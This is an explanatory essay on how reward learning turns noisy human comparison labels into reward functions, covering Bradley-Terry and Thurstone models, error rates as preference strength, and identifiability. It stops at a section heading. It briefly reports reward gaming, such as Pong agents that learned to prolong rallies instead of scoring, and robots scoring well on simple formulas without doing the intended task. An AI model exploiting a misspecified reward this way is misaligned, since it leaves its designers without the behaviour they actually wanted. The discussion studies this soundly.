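# What noisy human comparison labels reveal about preferences in reward learning

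## How comparisons of behaviour become a reward function

Reward learning uses machine learning to turn human judgments into a numerical measure of how good a system's behaviour is, which then becomes the target for training the system. Engineers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings might roughly capture the intended behaviour, but the robot could often score well on it without doing what anyone wanted.

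The human judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person looks at two short clips of behaviour, or two chatbot answers, and picks the one that seems better. People sometimes pick the worse one, and they may do so more often when the two are close in quality. Whether these errors carry information about how strongly a person prefers one option depends on how a program turns comparisons into rewards.

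### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which produces the next state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely. Over many attempts the agent shifts towards the actions that bring more reward.

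A full run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. If the thermostat reads 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the return is 2. Many tasks discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the third reward counts for 0.81 and the fourth for about 0.73, so the return falls to 1.54. When chance affects what happens next, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.

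A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as three successive temperatures and the heater settings between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines segments as containing states and actions but no rewards. Suppose nobody has written down the thermostat's reward rule. The labeller, who lives in the room, sees segment A (65, 66, 67 degrees) and segment B (69, 70, 71 degrees) and picks B. The program stores both segments and the choice. It then has to infer a reward for every state from a collection of such records.

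### Collecting the comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks represent the policy. They applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games, and real people who knew little about the algorithm made the comparisons. Earlier, Riad Akrour and colleagues had asked for preferences between whole trajectories in much smaller problems, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used trajectory segments, with a simulated person answering.

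The labellers, mostly contractors, saw two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. Their instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. They could also press "tie" if the clips looked about equally good, or "can't tell" if they could not make sense of them. Christiano and colleagues gave a chosen clip a weight of 1, gave each clip a weight of 0.5 in a tie, and left "can't tell" answers out of the database. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

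The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. With very short clips, labellers needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team aimed for the shortest length in that range. The team would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

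### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from the choices, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to the probability of each answer. Nearly all of this work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, the scores can take any value, positive or negative. For segments, the score is the return $R$, the sum of the estimated rewards within the segment:

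$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_A}$ gives the second, which depends only on the difference in return. Two segments with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better segment a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that the better segment is preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

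The formula assumes that people compare segments by the sum of the rewards inside them. Knox and colleagues, who call this sum the partial return, think the assumption is flawed and propose replacing the sum with another quantity. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

### Fitting the rewards

The program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which sums over all the labelled pairs:

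$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) + \mu_B \log P(B \text{ preferred to } A)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the recorded weights. When the labeller makes a clear choice, the chosen option gets 1 and the other gets 0. In a tie, each gets one half. For a clear choice, one of the two terms is zero, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen option.

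In the thermostat example, an untrained network might give the cold segment A a return of 1.0 and the comfortable segment B a return of 0.5. The formula then gives the labeller's choice of B a probability of 38%, so the loss on this label is 0.97. To reduce the loss, the program raises B's return and lowers A's, each in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a label of this kind, the size of that slope is 1 minus the probability of the observed choice, or 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, B rises to 0.81 and A falls to 0.69. The probability of the labeller's choice rises to 53%, and the loss drops to 0.63.

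A real system adjusts the weights of a network, which changes the returns. One label therefore also raises the estimated reward of other states that resemble those in B, so a few hundred labels can cover far more situations than any labeller sees. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the options' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

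The size of the loss depends on how far apart the model places the two segments:

| Difference in return | Probability of choosing the better segment | Loss if the labeller chooses it | Loss if the labeller chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is small when the labeller agrees with a confident prediction and large when the labeller disagrees. If the labeller marks a tie, the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal, so training moves them closer together.

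Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length, so the loss stays the same. The labels therefore do not determine where zero lies, so Christiano and colleagues shifted their fitted rewards to an average of zero. They also rescaled them to a fixed spread because they considered the unit arbitrary too.

### The loop between reward and policy

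Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward function and trained the agent on it at the same time, using three processes. In the first, the agent acted in its environment and improved its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the estimated reward in place of a true one. The second took pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and sent them to the labeller. The third refitted the reward function to all the comparisons so far and passed the new version to the agent. The team trained several reward networks on different samples of the labels and preferred to ask about pairs for which the networks' predictions differed, although in some tasks choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

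People have to keep providing labels throughout training because the agent's behaviour changes. A reward function that fits the clumsy movements of an untrained agent may give the wrong rewards to a better one. In one experiment where all labels were collected at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

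With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 human labels, agents learned substantially on most of seven Atari games, and on some they equalled or beat agents trained on the true reward. The best-known result is a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that this took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the robot that learned from it flipped less elegantly.

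The same scheme is in use today, and the labeller need not be a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model (a program that handles both images and text) labels the behaviour of a simulated robot arm, and training alternates between updating the reward function and the policy. Labelling every pair is impractical even for a machine, since 100 segments make 4,950 pairs. *RENEW* (2026) keeps the formula and the three kinds of label but uses them to correct a learned model of how the environment behaves.

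### From clips to chatbot answers

The main application is now language models, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prompt takes the place of the state, and the whole response counts as a single action with a single reward. There is usually no later step, so there is nothing to discount. In Knox and colleagues' terms, each prompt and its response form a segment of length 1.

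Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments of chatbot answers. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, scores each response. The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between the two scores just as it takes the difference between two returns.

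*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a large-scale use of the procedure. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. They then shifted the fitted scores so that responses written by people averaged zero, because here too the labels do not determine the zero point.

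### Order and size

A ranking gives only ordinal information, which is the order of the options. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the distinction with someone choosing a holiday destination who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person might like Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff, or barely more than Amsterdam, and the ranking would be the same.

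A ranking is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but when chance is involved, the choice can also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and can either go to Bangkok for certain or take a ticket with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. If Cardiff is worth 1 and Amsterdam 0, the ticket is worth 0.5 on average. The traveller should choose Bangkok if it is worth 0.75 but the ticket if Bangkok is worth 0.25, although the ranking of the cities is the same in both cases. An agent that maximises expected return faces choices of this kind whenever its actions have uncertain results, so a reward function with the right order but the wrong gaps can lead it to the wrong action.

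Cardinal values do not need a natural zero or unit. Suppose Amsterdam is worth 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1. If we rescale the values so that Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is worth 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Fahrenheit and Celsius also differ only in their zero and unit. The arbitrary zero and unit of a fitted reward therefore don't prevent it from holding cardinal information.

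The labels are a more serious obstacle, because each one records which option the labeller preferred but not by how much. Some companies do ask their labellers how much better one response is, but almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. The loss doesn't tie a single label to a particular gap either. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 0.31 when B leads by 1, 0.13 when it leads by 2 and 0.05 when it leads by 3, and it keeps shrinking as the lead grows. Yet the learned reward function has gaps of definite sizes, and the agent accepts or declines risks according to them. No labeller stated those sizes, so we still need to explain where they come from.

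## Theory: how an error rate can measure the strength of a preference

The sizes of the differences in return come from contradictions among the labels. Suppose the labeller in the thermostat example compares the cold segment with the comfortable one 100 times and picks the comfortable one 73 times. Increasing the difference between their returns lowers the loss on those 73 labels and raises it on the other 27. The total loss is lowest at a difference of about 1, where the formula gives the comfortable segment a 73% chance of being picked. If the labeller picks the cold segment only 12 times, the best difference is about 2. If the labeller never picks it, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference is best.

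The error rate on a pair is the share of labels that go against the labeller's own ranking of the two options. In this example, the program in effect uses the error rate to measure preference strength, meaning how much better one option is than the other for the labeller. That makes sense only if people err less often when the gap is larger. Psychologists and economists worked out the conditions for such a measurement long before robots were trained on comparisons.

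### Weights, handwriting and money

In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Gustav Fechner sought to measure a sensation by treating it as the sum of many small increments. He started from Weber's law, under which a sensation grows by the same amount whenever the stimulus grows by the same proportion. Logarithms grow in the same way. Going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100 adds 0.041 to the base-10 logarithm. Fechner concluded that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

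The usual unit for these steps is the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can detect. But detection has no sharp boundary. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) points out that Fechner accepted that someone comparing two nearly equal stimuli will sometimes get the order wrong, however close the two are. An experimenter therefore has to pick a percentage between 50 and 100, say 75%, and call a difference just noticeable when people get the order right that often.

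Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner's lasting idea was to measure subjective differences by adding up sensitivity, which is the rate at which the chance of a "greater" judgment rises as the second stimulus moves away from the first. They reject the account, often given in textbooks, that he assumed all just noticeable differences feel equal and then counted them. Neither of his two derivations of the logarithmic law uses just noticeable differences, and he regarded counting them as an approximation. Subjective differences measured by his method are additive, so if b lies between a and c, the difference from a to c is the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c. The use of error rates in reward learning depends on the same additivity.

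Fechner's stimuli had a physical size. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to measure qualities that have none, such as the quality of handwriting. People can say which of two handwriting samples is better, but they don't always give the same answer. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* models each look at a sample as producing an impression of its quality, which varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so the worse sample is chosen more often when the two typical values are close than when they are far apart.

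Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution on it. In the simplest case, all samples vary equally and independently, and the distance between two of them is $\sqrt{2}\,x$, where $x$ is the number of standard deviations that a table of the normal distribution lists for the observed proportion. If an observer prefers one sample 84% of the time, $x$ is about 1 and the distance is about 1.41. The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ because the difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for a fitted reward.

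Economists came to the idea later. Most economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a person faced with the same options makes the same choice, although experiments had shown otherwise. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed several ways to deal with the inconsistency, such as calling it a mistake or calling it indifference. They preferred to build it into the theory. On their definition, a utility function must satisfy

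$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d)$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$, and $u$ is utility. A person who picks $a$ over $b$ more reliably than $c$ over $d$ then has a larger utility gap between the first two.

### From choice rates to differences

Davidson and Marschak's definition ranks the gaps but gives no formula for them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied one in 1959 with a rule that, for two options, is the Bradley-Terry model. He derived it by assuming that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available.

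Reward learning normally runs the formula forwards, from rewards to choice probabilities. To measure strength we run it backwards. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the better option and $\Delta$ the difference in return. The chance of the other answer is $1-p$, and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\Delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

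Preference strength is therefore the log-odds of the choice. A labeller who picks the better option 73% of the time has odds of 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 gives a strength of about 1. A rate of 88% gives odds of 7.3 to 1 and a strength of about 2, and 95% gives odds of 19 to 1 and a strength of about 3. The labels show which option is better and, through the error rate, how much better it is.

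Any percentage has a log-odds, so this calculation always returns a number, even if the errors have nothing to do with strength. But a third option lets us test the model without knowing the true rewards. Suppose a labeller picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a reward difference of about 1, so A should lead C by about 2, and the labeller should pick A over C 88% of the time. If the labeller instead picks A over C 75% of the time, or 99%, no set of rewards can produce all three rates under the model.

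### The choice of curve

The link function converts a difference in reward into a choice probability. It is logistic in the Bradley-Terry model and normal in Thurstone's model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that both models can be derived by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it has a normal distribution.

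The two curves look alike, but the same choice rate does not correspond to the same size of difference on both. Because the unit is arbitrary, the fair comparison is between ratios, so the last two columns of the table give each difference as a multiple of the difference at a 73% choice rate.

| Rate of choosing the better option | Difference, logistic link | Difference, normal link | Multiple of the 73% gap, logistic | Multiple of the 73% gap, normal |
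|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The choice of link function hardly matters up to about 90%, but at 99.9% it changes the relative size of the gap by more than a third.

The check with three options can rule out some links. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the logistic link predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time, and the normal link predicts 89%. A link in which choice rates rise in a straight line with the difference predicts 96%, which is easy to tell apart from the other two. But separating 88% from 89% would take about 4,000 labels on A and C alone, even if the two 73% rates were known exactly. Reward learning uses the logistic curve mainly because it is convenient and fits well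 enough.

In principle, one can measure the strength of a preference without choosing a curve, as Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) sets out the two conditions that Debreu needed. The first, the quadruple condition, is that if people pick $a$ over $b$ at least as reliably as $c$ over $d$, they must also pick $a$ over $c$ at least as reliably as $b$ over $d$. This comes from rearranging an inequality, since $u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d)$ is equivalent to $u(a)-u(c) \ge u(b)-u(d)$. The second condition requires a rich supply of options. For example, if people pick $a$ over one option 90% of the time and over another 60% of the time, there must be other options over which they pick $a$ at every rate in between.

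When both conditions hold, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice rates. Davidson and Marschak add that this function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so it is cardinal. Their "stochastic midpoint" shows how this works. Given a good option $a$ and a bad option $b$, the midpoint is an option $c$ such that people pick $a$ over $c$ exactly as often as they pick $c$ over $b$. Equal rates mean equal utility gaps, so $c$ lies halfway between $a$ and $b$, whether the common rate is 70% or 90%. Finding the midpoints of the two halves gives the quarters, and so on. This procedure requires many labels on every pair and an available option at each midpoint. The logistic formula avoids that work by assuming how choice rates depend on utility differences.

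### What else moves the error rate

So far the labeller has been equally careful throughout. Researchers who want to allow for differences in care multiply the reward difference by a number β, the rationality coefficient:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_A-R_B)}}$$

At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and the error rate falls towards zero as β grows. The log-odds of picking the better segment now equal β times the difference in reward, so we can estimate only that product from the labels. Picking the better segment 88% of the time is consistent with a difference of 2 and β = 1, a difference of 1 and β = 2, or a difference of 20 and β = 0.1. If one labeller picks the better segment 88% of the time and another 73%, the first may care twice as much about the difference between the segments, or may simply be paying more attention.

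For one labeller with a constant β, the confound is mostly harmless. It multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes, and the unit of the reward was arbitrary anyway. The confound matters when the utility behind the choices has a fixed unit. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2026) use comparisons to recover how probable an expert considers different values of a quantity. They assume that the expert's utility is the logarithm of that probability density, and their formula for recovering the density contains the noise level of the choices. Under their model, doubling the assumed noise doubles every difference in log density, so the same answers could come from an expert with a vague opinion or a firm one.

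A β that changes from pair to pair does more damage, because it distorts the relative sizes too. Quality scales in Thurstone's day relied on the principle that equally often noticed differences are equal. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, showed that this holds only if all the items are equally ambiguous. He imagined three handwriting samples of increasing quality, A, B and C, where the judges' impressions of B spread 1.5 times as widely as those of A, and their impressions of C spread 1.5 times as widely as those of B. The judges would pick the better sample 71% of the time both for A and B and for B and C, even though the gap in quality from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B. Thurstone thought it safe to assume equal ambiguity for metal cylinders that look identical, but hardly for English compositions, which are more like chatbot answers.

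Some pairs are also easier to compare than others for reasons unrelated to the value of either option. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection in a letter to Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016) retell in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If "slightly" means that he picks the option he favors 52% of the time, the logistic model predicts that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time. The two bicycles differ in few respects, so even a small advantage is obvious. Ryan reports the same weakness in experiments on gambles, where people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, however small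 the difference. People would probably also choose consistently between two clips of a robot that are identical except for one stumble.

Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes discussed Savage's example and conceded that they could not fully account for it. Baccelli and Mongin entirely reject the reading of choice rates as preference strength. They argue that the conditions in theorems like Debreu's involve only choice probabilities, so a utility difference derived from such a theorem restates a choice probability, and calling it a strength of preference requires a separate reason. They also find it strange to attribute a well-ordered set of preference strengths to people whose choices are erratic.

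They also point out that the utility is cardinal only relative to the form of the model, which matters for reward learning. If three outcomes have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the labeller picks each over the next one down 73% of the time. Luce's version of the same model uses the exponentials of these rewards (7.4, 2.7 and 1) and computes the probabilities from ratios instead of differences. Both versions predict identical labels, but an agent that maximises the first set of numbers is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, while an agent that maximises the second set takes the gamble, which is worth 4.2 on average against 2.7.

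Choice rates between single outcomes therefore can't determine how much risk an agent should accept. The designer determines that by choosing to add up and average log-odds. Comparisons of segments constrain this choice somewhat, because the reward has to add up within each segment, and the next two sections examine how much. Some uses don't depend on the choice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best of several sampled responses just needs to put them in the right order.

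### Three kinds of error

Even when β is constant and the options are equally clear, a labeller may make errors that carry no information about the strength of a preference. Suppose a labeller always knows which option is better but hits the wrong key one time in ten. This is a random flip, an error that reverses the label with the same probability however far apart the options are. The labeller is right 90% of the time whether the difference is tiny or huge.

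Inverting these rates with the logistic formula gives a difference of 2.2 for every pair. With three options ranked A, B, C, these differences are inconsistent. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, the labeller should pick A over C 98.8% of the time, but the actual rate is again 90%. A program that fits the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs gives no warning of this. It returns the scores with the lowest loss, which place neighbouring options 1.63 apart, even if the labeller thinks A and B are almost equally good and C is terrible. The fitted gaps then reflect the options' positions in the ranking and how often the labeller picks the wrong option by mistake.

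Christiano and colleagues combined the two kinds of error when they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. They reasoned that people have some constant probability of making an error, which does not shrink to zero even when the difference is extreme. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to a 5% chance of a flip on top of the logistic errors:

$$p = 0.05 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

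The error rate can't fall below 5% under this formula. The table shows how often each of the three kinds of labeller chooses the better option.

| True difference | Logistic errors only | Random flips only (10%) | Logistic errors and a 10% chance of a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 90% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 90% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 94.8% |

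In the last column, small differences are still easy to tell apart, but large ones are not. Anyone who knows about the 10% can correct for it by calculating the difference as the logarithm of $(p-0.05)/(0.95-p)$. Without this correction, a true difference of 4 looks like 2.6, and no difference can look larger than 2.9. Even with the correction, large differences are hard to distinguish because the rates for differences of 4 and 6 are only 1.4 percentage points apart, while chance moves a rate measured from 100 labels by about 2.4 points in either direction.

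In return, Christiano and colleagues gained protection against slips. Under the plain logistic formula, the loss on a wrong label has no upper limit, so one careless answer on an obvious pair can pull the estimated rewards of two very different segments closer together. With the 5% floor, the loss on one label never exceeds 3.0.

A floor makes large differences hard to detect but not impossible, because the curve keeps rising slightly. In an example from Ryan, choice rates rise with the difference in utility only until they reach 75%. With options worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, people choose the first over the second 55% of the time, so it must be better, yet they choose each of them over the third exactly 75% of the time. A scale on which larger differences always gave higher choice rates would have to place the first two options equally far above the third, but also place the first above the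 second. No such scale exists, and more labels would not help.

### How many labels it takes

An observed choice rate differs from the true one by chance, and the log-odds formula magnifies the difference. With $n$ independent labels on a pair, the standard error of the rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The log-odds change $1/(p(1-p))$ times as fast as the rate, so multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated strength:

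$$\text{standard error of } \Delta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

For 100 labels and $p = 0.73$, this comes to 0.23, so the estimate is 0.99 give or take 0.23. For $p = 0.99$, it comes to 1.0, on an estimate of 4.6. The second pair would need about 2,000 labels to match the precision of the first, because precision depends on the number of errors, and 100 labels at 99% contain one error on average. Thurstone also warned that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable as measurements of distance, and his weighting formula gives 0.55 almost nine times the influence of 0.99.

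Pairs near 50% are also a poor source because the standard error is large relative to the estimated difference. When the labeller picks the better option 55% of the time, 100 labels give an estimated difference of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so they barely establish which option is better. The standard error is smallest relative to the difference, at 15%, when the labeller picks the better option about 92% of the time.

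The approximation fails when errors are very rare. A labeller with a true rate of 99% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 labels right. The observed odds are then 100 to 0, and the estimated strength is infinite. Davidson and Marschak knew this problem from an old saying in psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Everybody prefers six cents to five, and everybody prefers a large sum of money to nothing, so both choice rates are 100% and the theory would imply that the two gaps are the same size. To deal with this, they assumed that every choice rate lies strictly between 0 and 1 and avoided such pairs in their experiments.

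Obvious pairs turn up all the time in reward learning, and in practice something other than the labels keeps the reward finite. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start from a rough reward available in advance and learn a correction to it from comparisons. Their theory puts a squared penalty on the correction, but their program instead confines it to values between -1 and 1. They adopted this limit for other reasons, but it also stops the learned part of the reward from growing without bound.

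The size of a finite difference obtained in this way depends on the penalty and the number of labels, so it does not measure the strength of the preference. Suppose a program adds half the square of the difference to the loss, and the labeller never errs. The best difference is 0.40 after 1 label, 1.63 after 10, and 3.36 after 100, even though the preference has not changed.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made error-free pairs a central objection to the Bradley-Terry model in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). Developers of language models usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. But if one answer always wins, its reward advantage has no upper limit and can outweigh any penalty. Azar and colleagues replaced the log-odds with the choice probability itself, which can't exceed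 1. Their training method aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, with its size set by the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore still limits training, but the method doesn't recover how strong the preferences are. Preferring six cents to five still receives the same value as preferring a fortune to nothing, because both choices are certain.

### One label per pair

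All these calculations assume that people label the same pair many times. That happens when people rank whole chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. But in training data for reward models, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the observed choice rate for any given pair is 0% or 100%. This gives $N/2$ labels for $N$ responses, whereas scoring $N$ items separately would take a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$.

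The program can still learn from error rates because it pools labels across pairs. Suppose it assumes that a room loses a fixed amount of reward for every degree away from the target temperature. It receives 100 different pairs, each labelled once, in which one room is a degree closer to the target than the other. If the labeller picks the closer room 73 times, the program estimates the fixed amount at about 1, because it treats the 100 pairs as repetitions of one comparison. A neural network pools labels less visibly, by giving similar rewards to segments or responses that it represents in a similar way.

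The same consistency test applies here. On another 100 pairs where the rooms differ by two degrees, the labeller should pick the closer room about 88 times. If they pick it 97 times, some assumption is wrong, but we can't tell which one from the labels. The second degree may matter more than the first, the link function may have the wrong shape, or the labeller may have been more careful with the second batch.

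Pooling doesn't remove the difficulty with near-certain choices either. In the conference version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) derive a bound on the error in a learned reward difference. The bound has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so it becomes useless for pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. They recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

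The larger risk is that pairs the program treats as alike differ in some way that the labeller can see. Suppose the labeller cares only about the noise of the heater and always picks the quieter room, while the program records only temperatures. If the quieter room is also closer to the target temperature in 73 of the 100 pairs, the program will infer a moderate preference for the target temperature and an error rate of 27%, even though the labeller has no such preference and made no errors. Pooling labels from several people can have the same effect, because a single reward function can't distinguish two perfectly consistent labellers who want different things from one labeller who often makes mistakes.

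## Theory: what error-free comparisons of segments can and cannot determine

If the labeller never errs and reports a tie only when the returns are equal, the error rate carries no information about how much two returns differ. But a segment's return is a sum of rewards, and the order of many different sums limits what the individual rewards can be. Perfect labels may therefore still provide some information about the gaps between rewards.

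### Which changes leave the labels the same

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, up to changes that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise with two functions. One of them, $f$, takes a reward function and returns the data that a labeller with those rewards would produce, such as a ranking of all segments. The other, $g$, takes a reward function and returns what we want to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for the purpose if, for any two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

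$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

If two reward functions produce the same labels for every comparison, no amount of data can distinguish them, and a program may learn either one. This is harmless if both lead to the same policy.

Skalse and colleagues describe each kind of data by its invariances, which are the changes to a reward function that leave the data as they were. Tripling every reward triples every return, so the ranking of segments and the best policy stay the same, and this ambiguity is harmless. Squaring the rewards can change the ranking. If step A earns 3 and step B earns 2, squaring gives 9 and 4, and A still ranks above B. But two B steps earn more than one A step before squaring (4 to 3) and less afterward (8 to 9), so a labeller who compares one A with two Bs can rule out one of the two reward functions.

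The framework assumes unlimited data and a labeller who follows the specified choice model. Skalse and colleagues name both as limitations. The results below are therefore an upper bound on what error-free labels can reveal.

### Two bounds

In their Theorem 3.10, Skalse and colleagues consider a labeller who ranks all segments that can occur in the environment, whatever their length. They prove that the ranking always leaves the scale of the rewards open. They also prove that it never leaves open more than the changes that keep the individual rewards in order and keep zero at zero, such as replacing rewards of −10, 0 and 9 with −10, 0 and 11. (Steps that can't happen may have any reward at all, since no segment contains them.)

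The comparisons determine the zero point of the reward because this labeller can compare segments of different lengths. The shortest segment is a single state with no step, and its return is 0, so preferring a one-step segment to it shows that the step's reward is positive. Training data usually pair segments of equal length, which leaves the zero point undetermined as well.

How much the comparisons determine, between the two bounds, depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, let the first action earn 1 and the second 1.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the labeller reports a tie with taking the second action once. Any reward function that preserves the tie must give the second action 1.9 times the reward of the first, so error-free labels determine this ratio exactly and leave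 only the scale undetermined.

The example for the other bound is an environment with only one non-zero reward. Changing that reward from one positive value to another only rescales the reward function, so the example doesn't show what goes wrong when the sizes of the rewards are undetermined, but a gamble does.

### A gamble that the ranking can't settle

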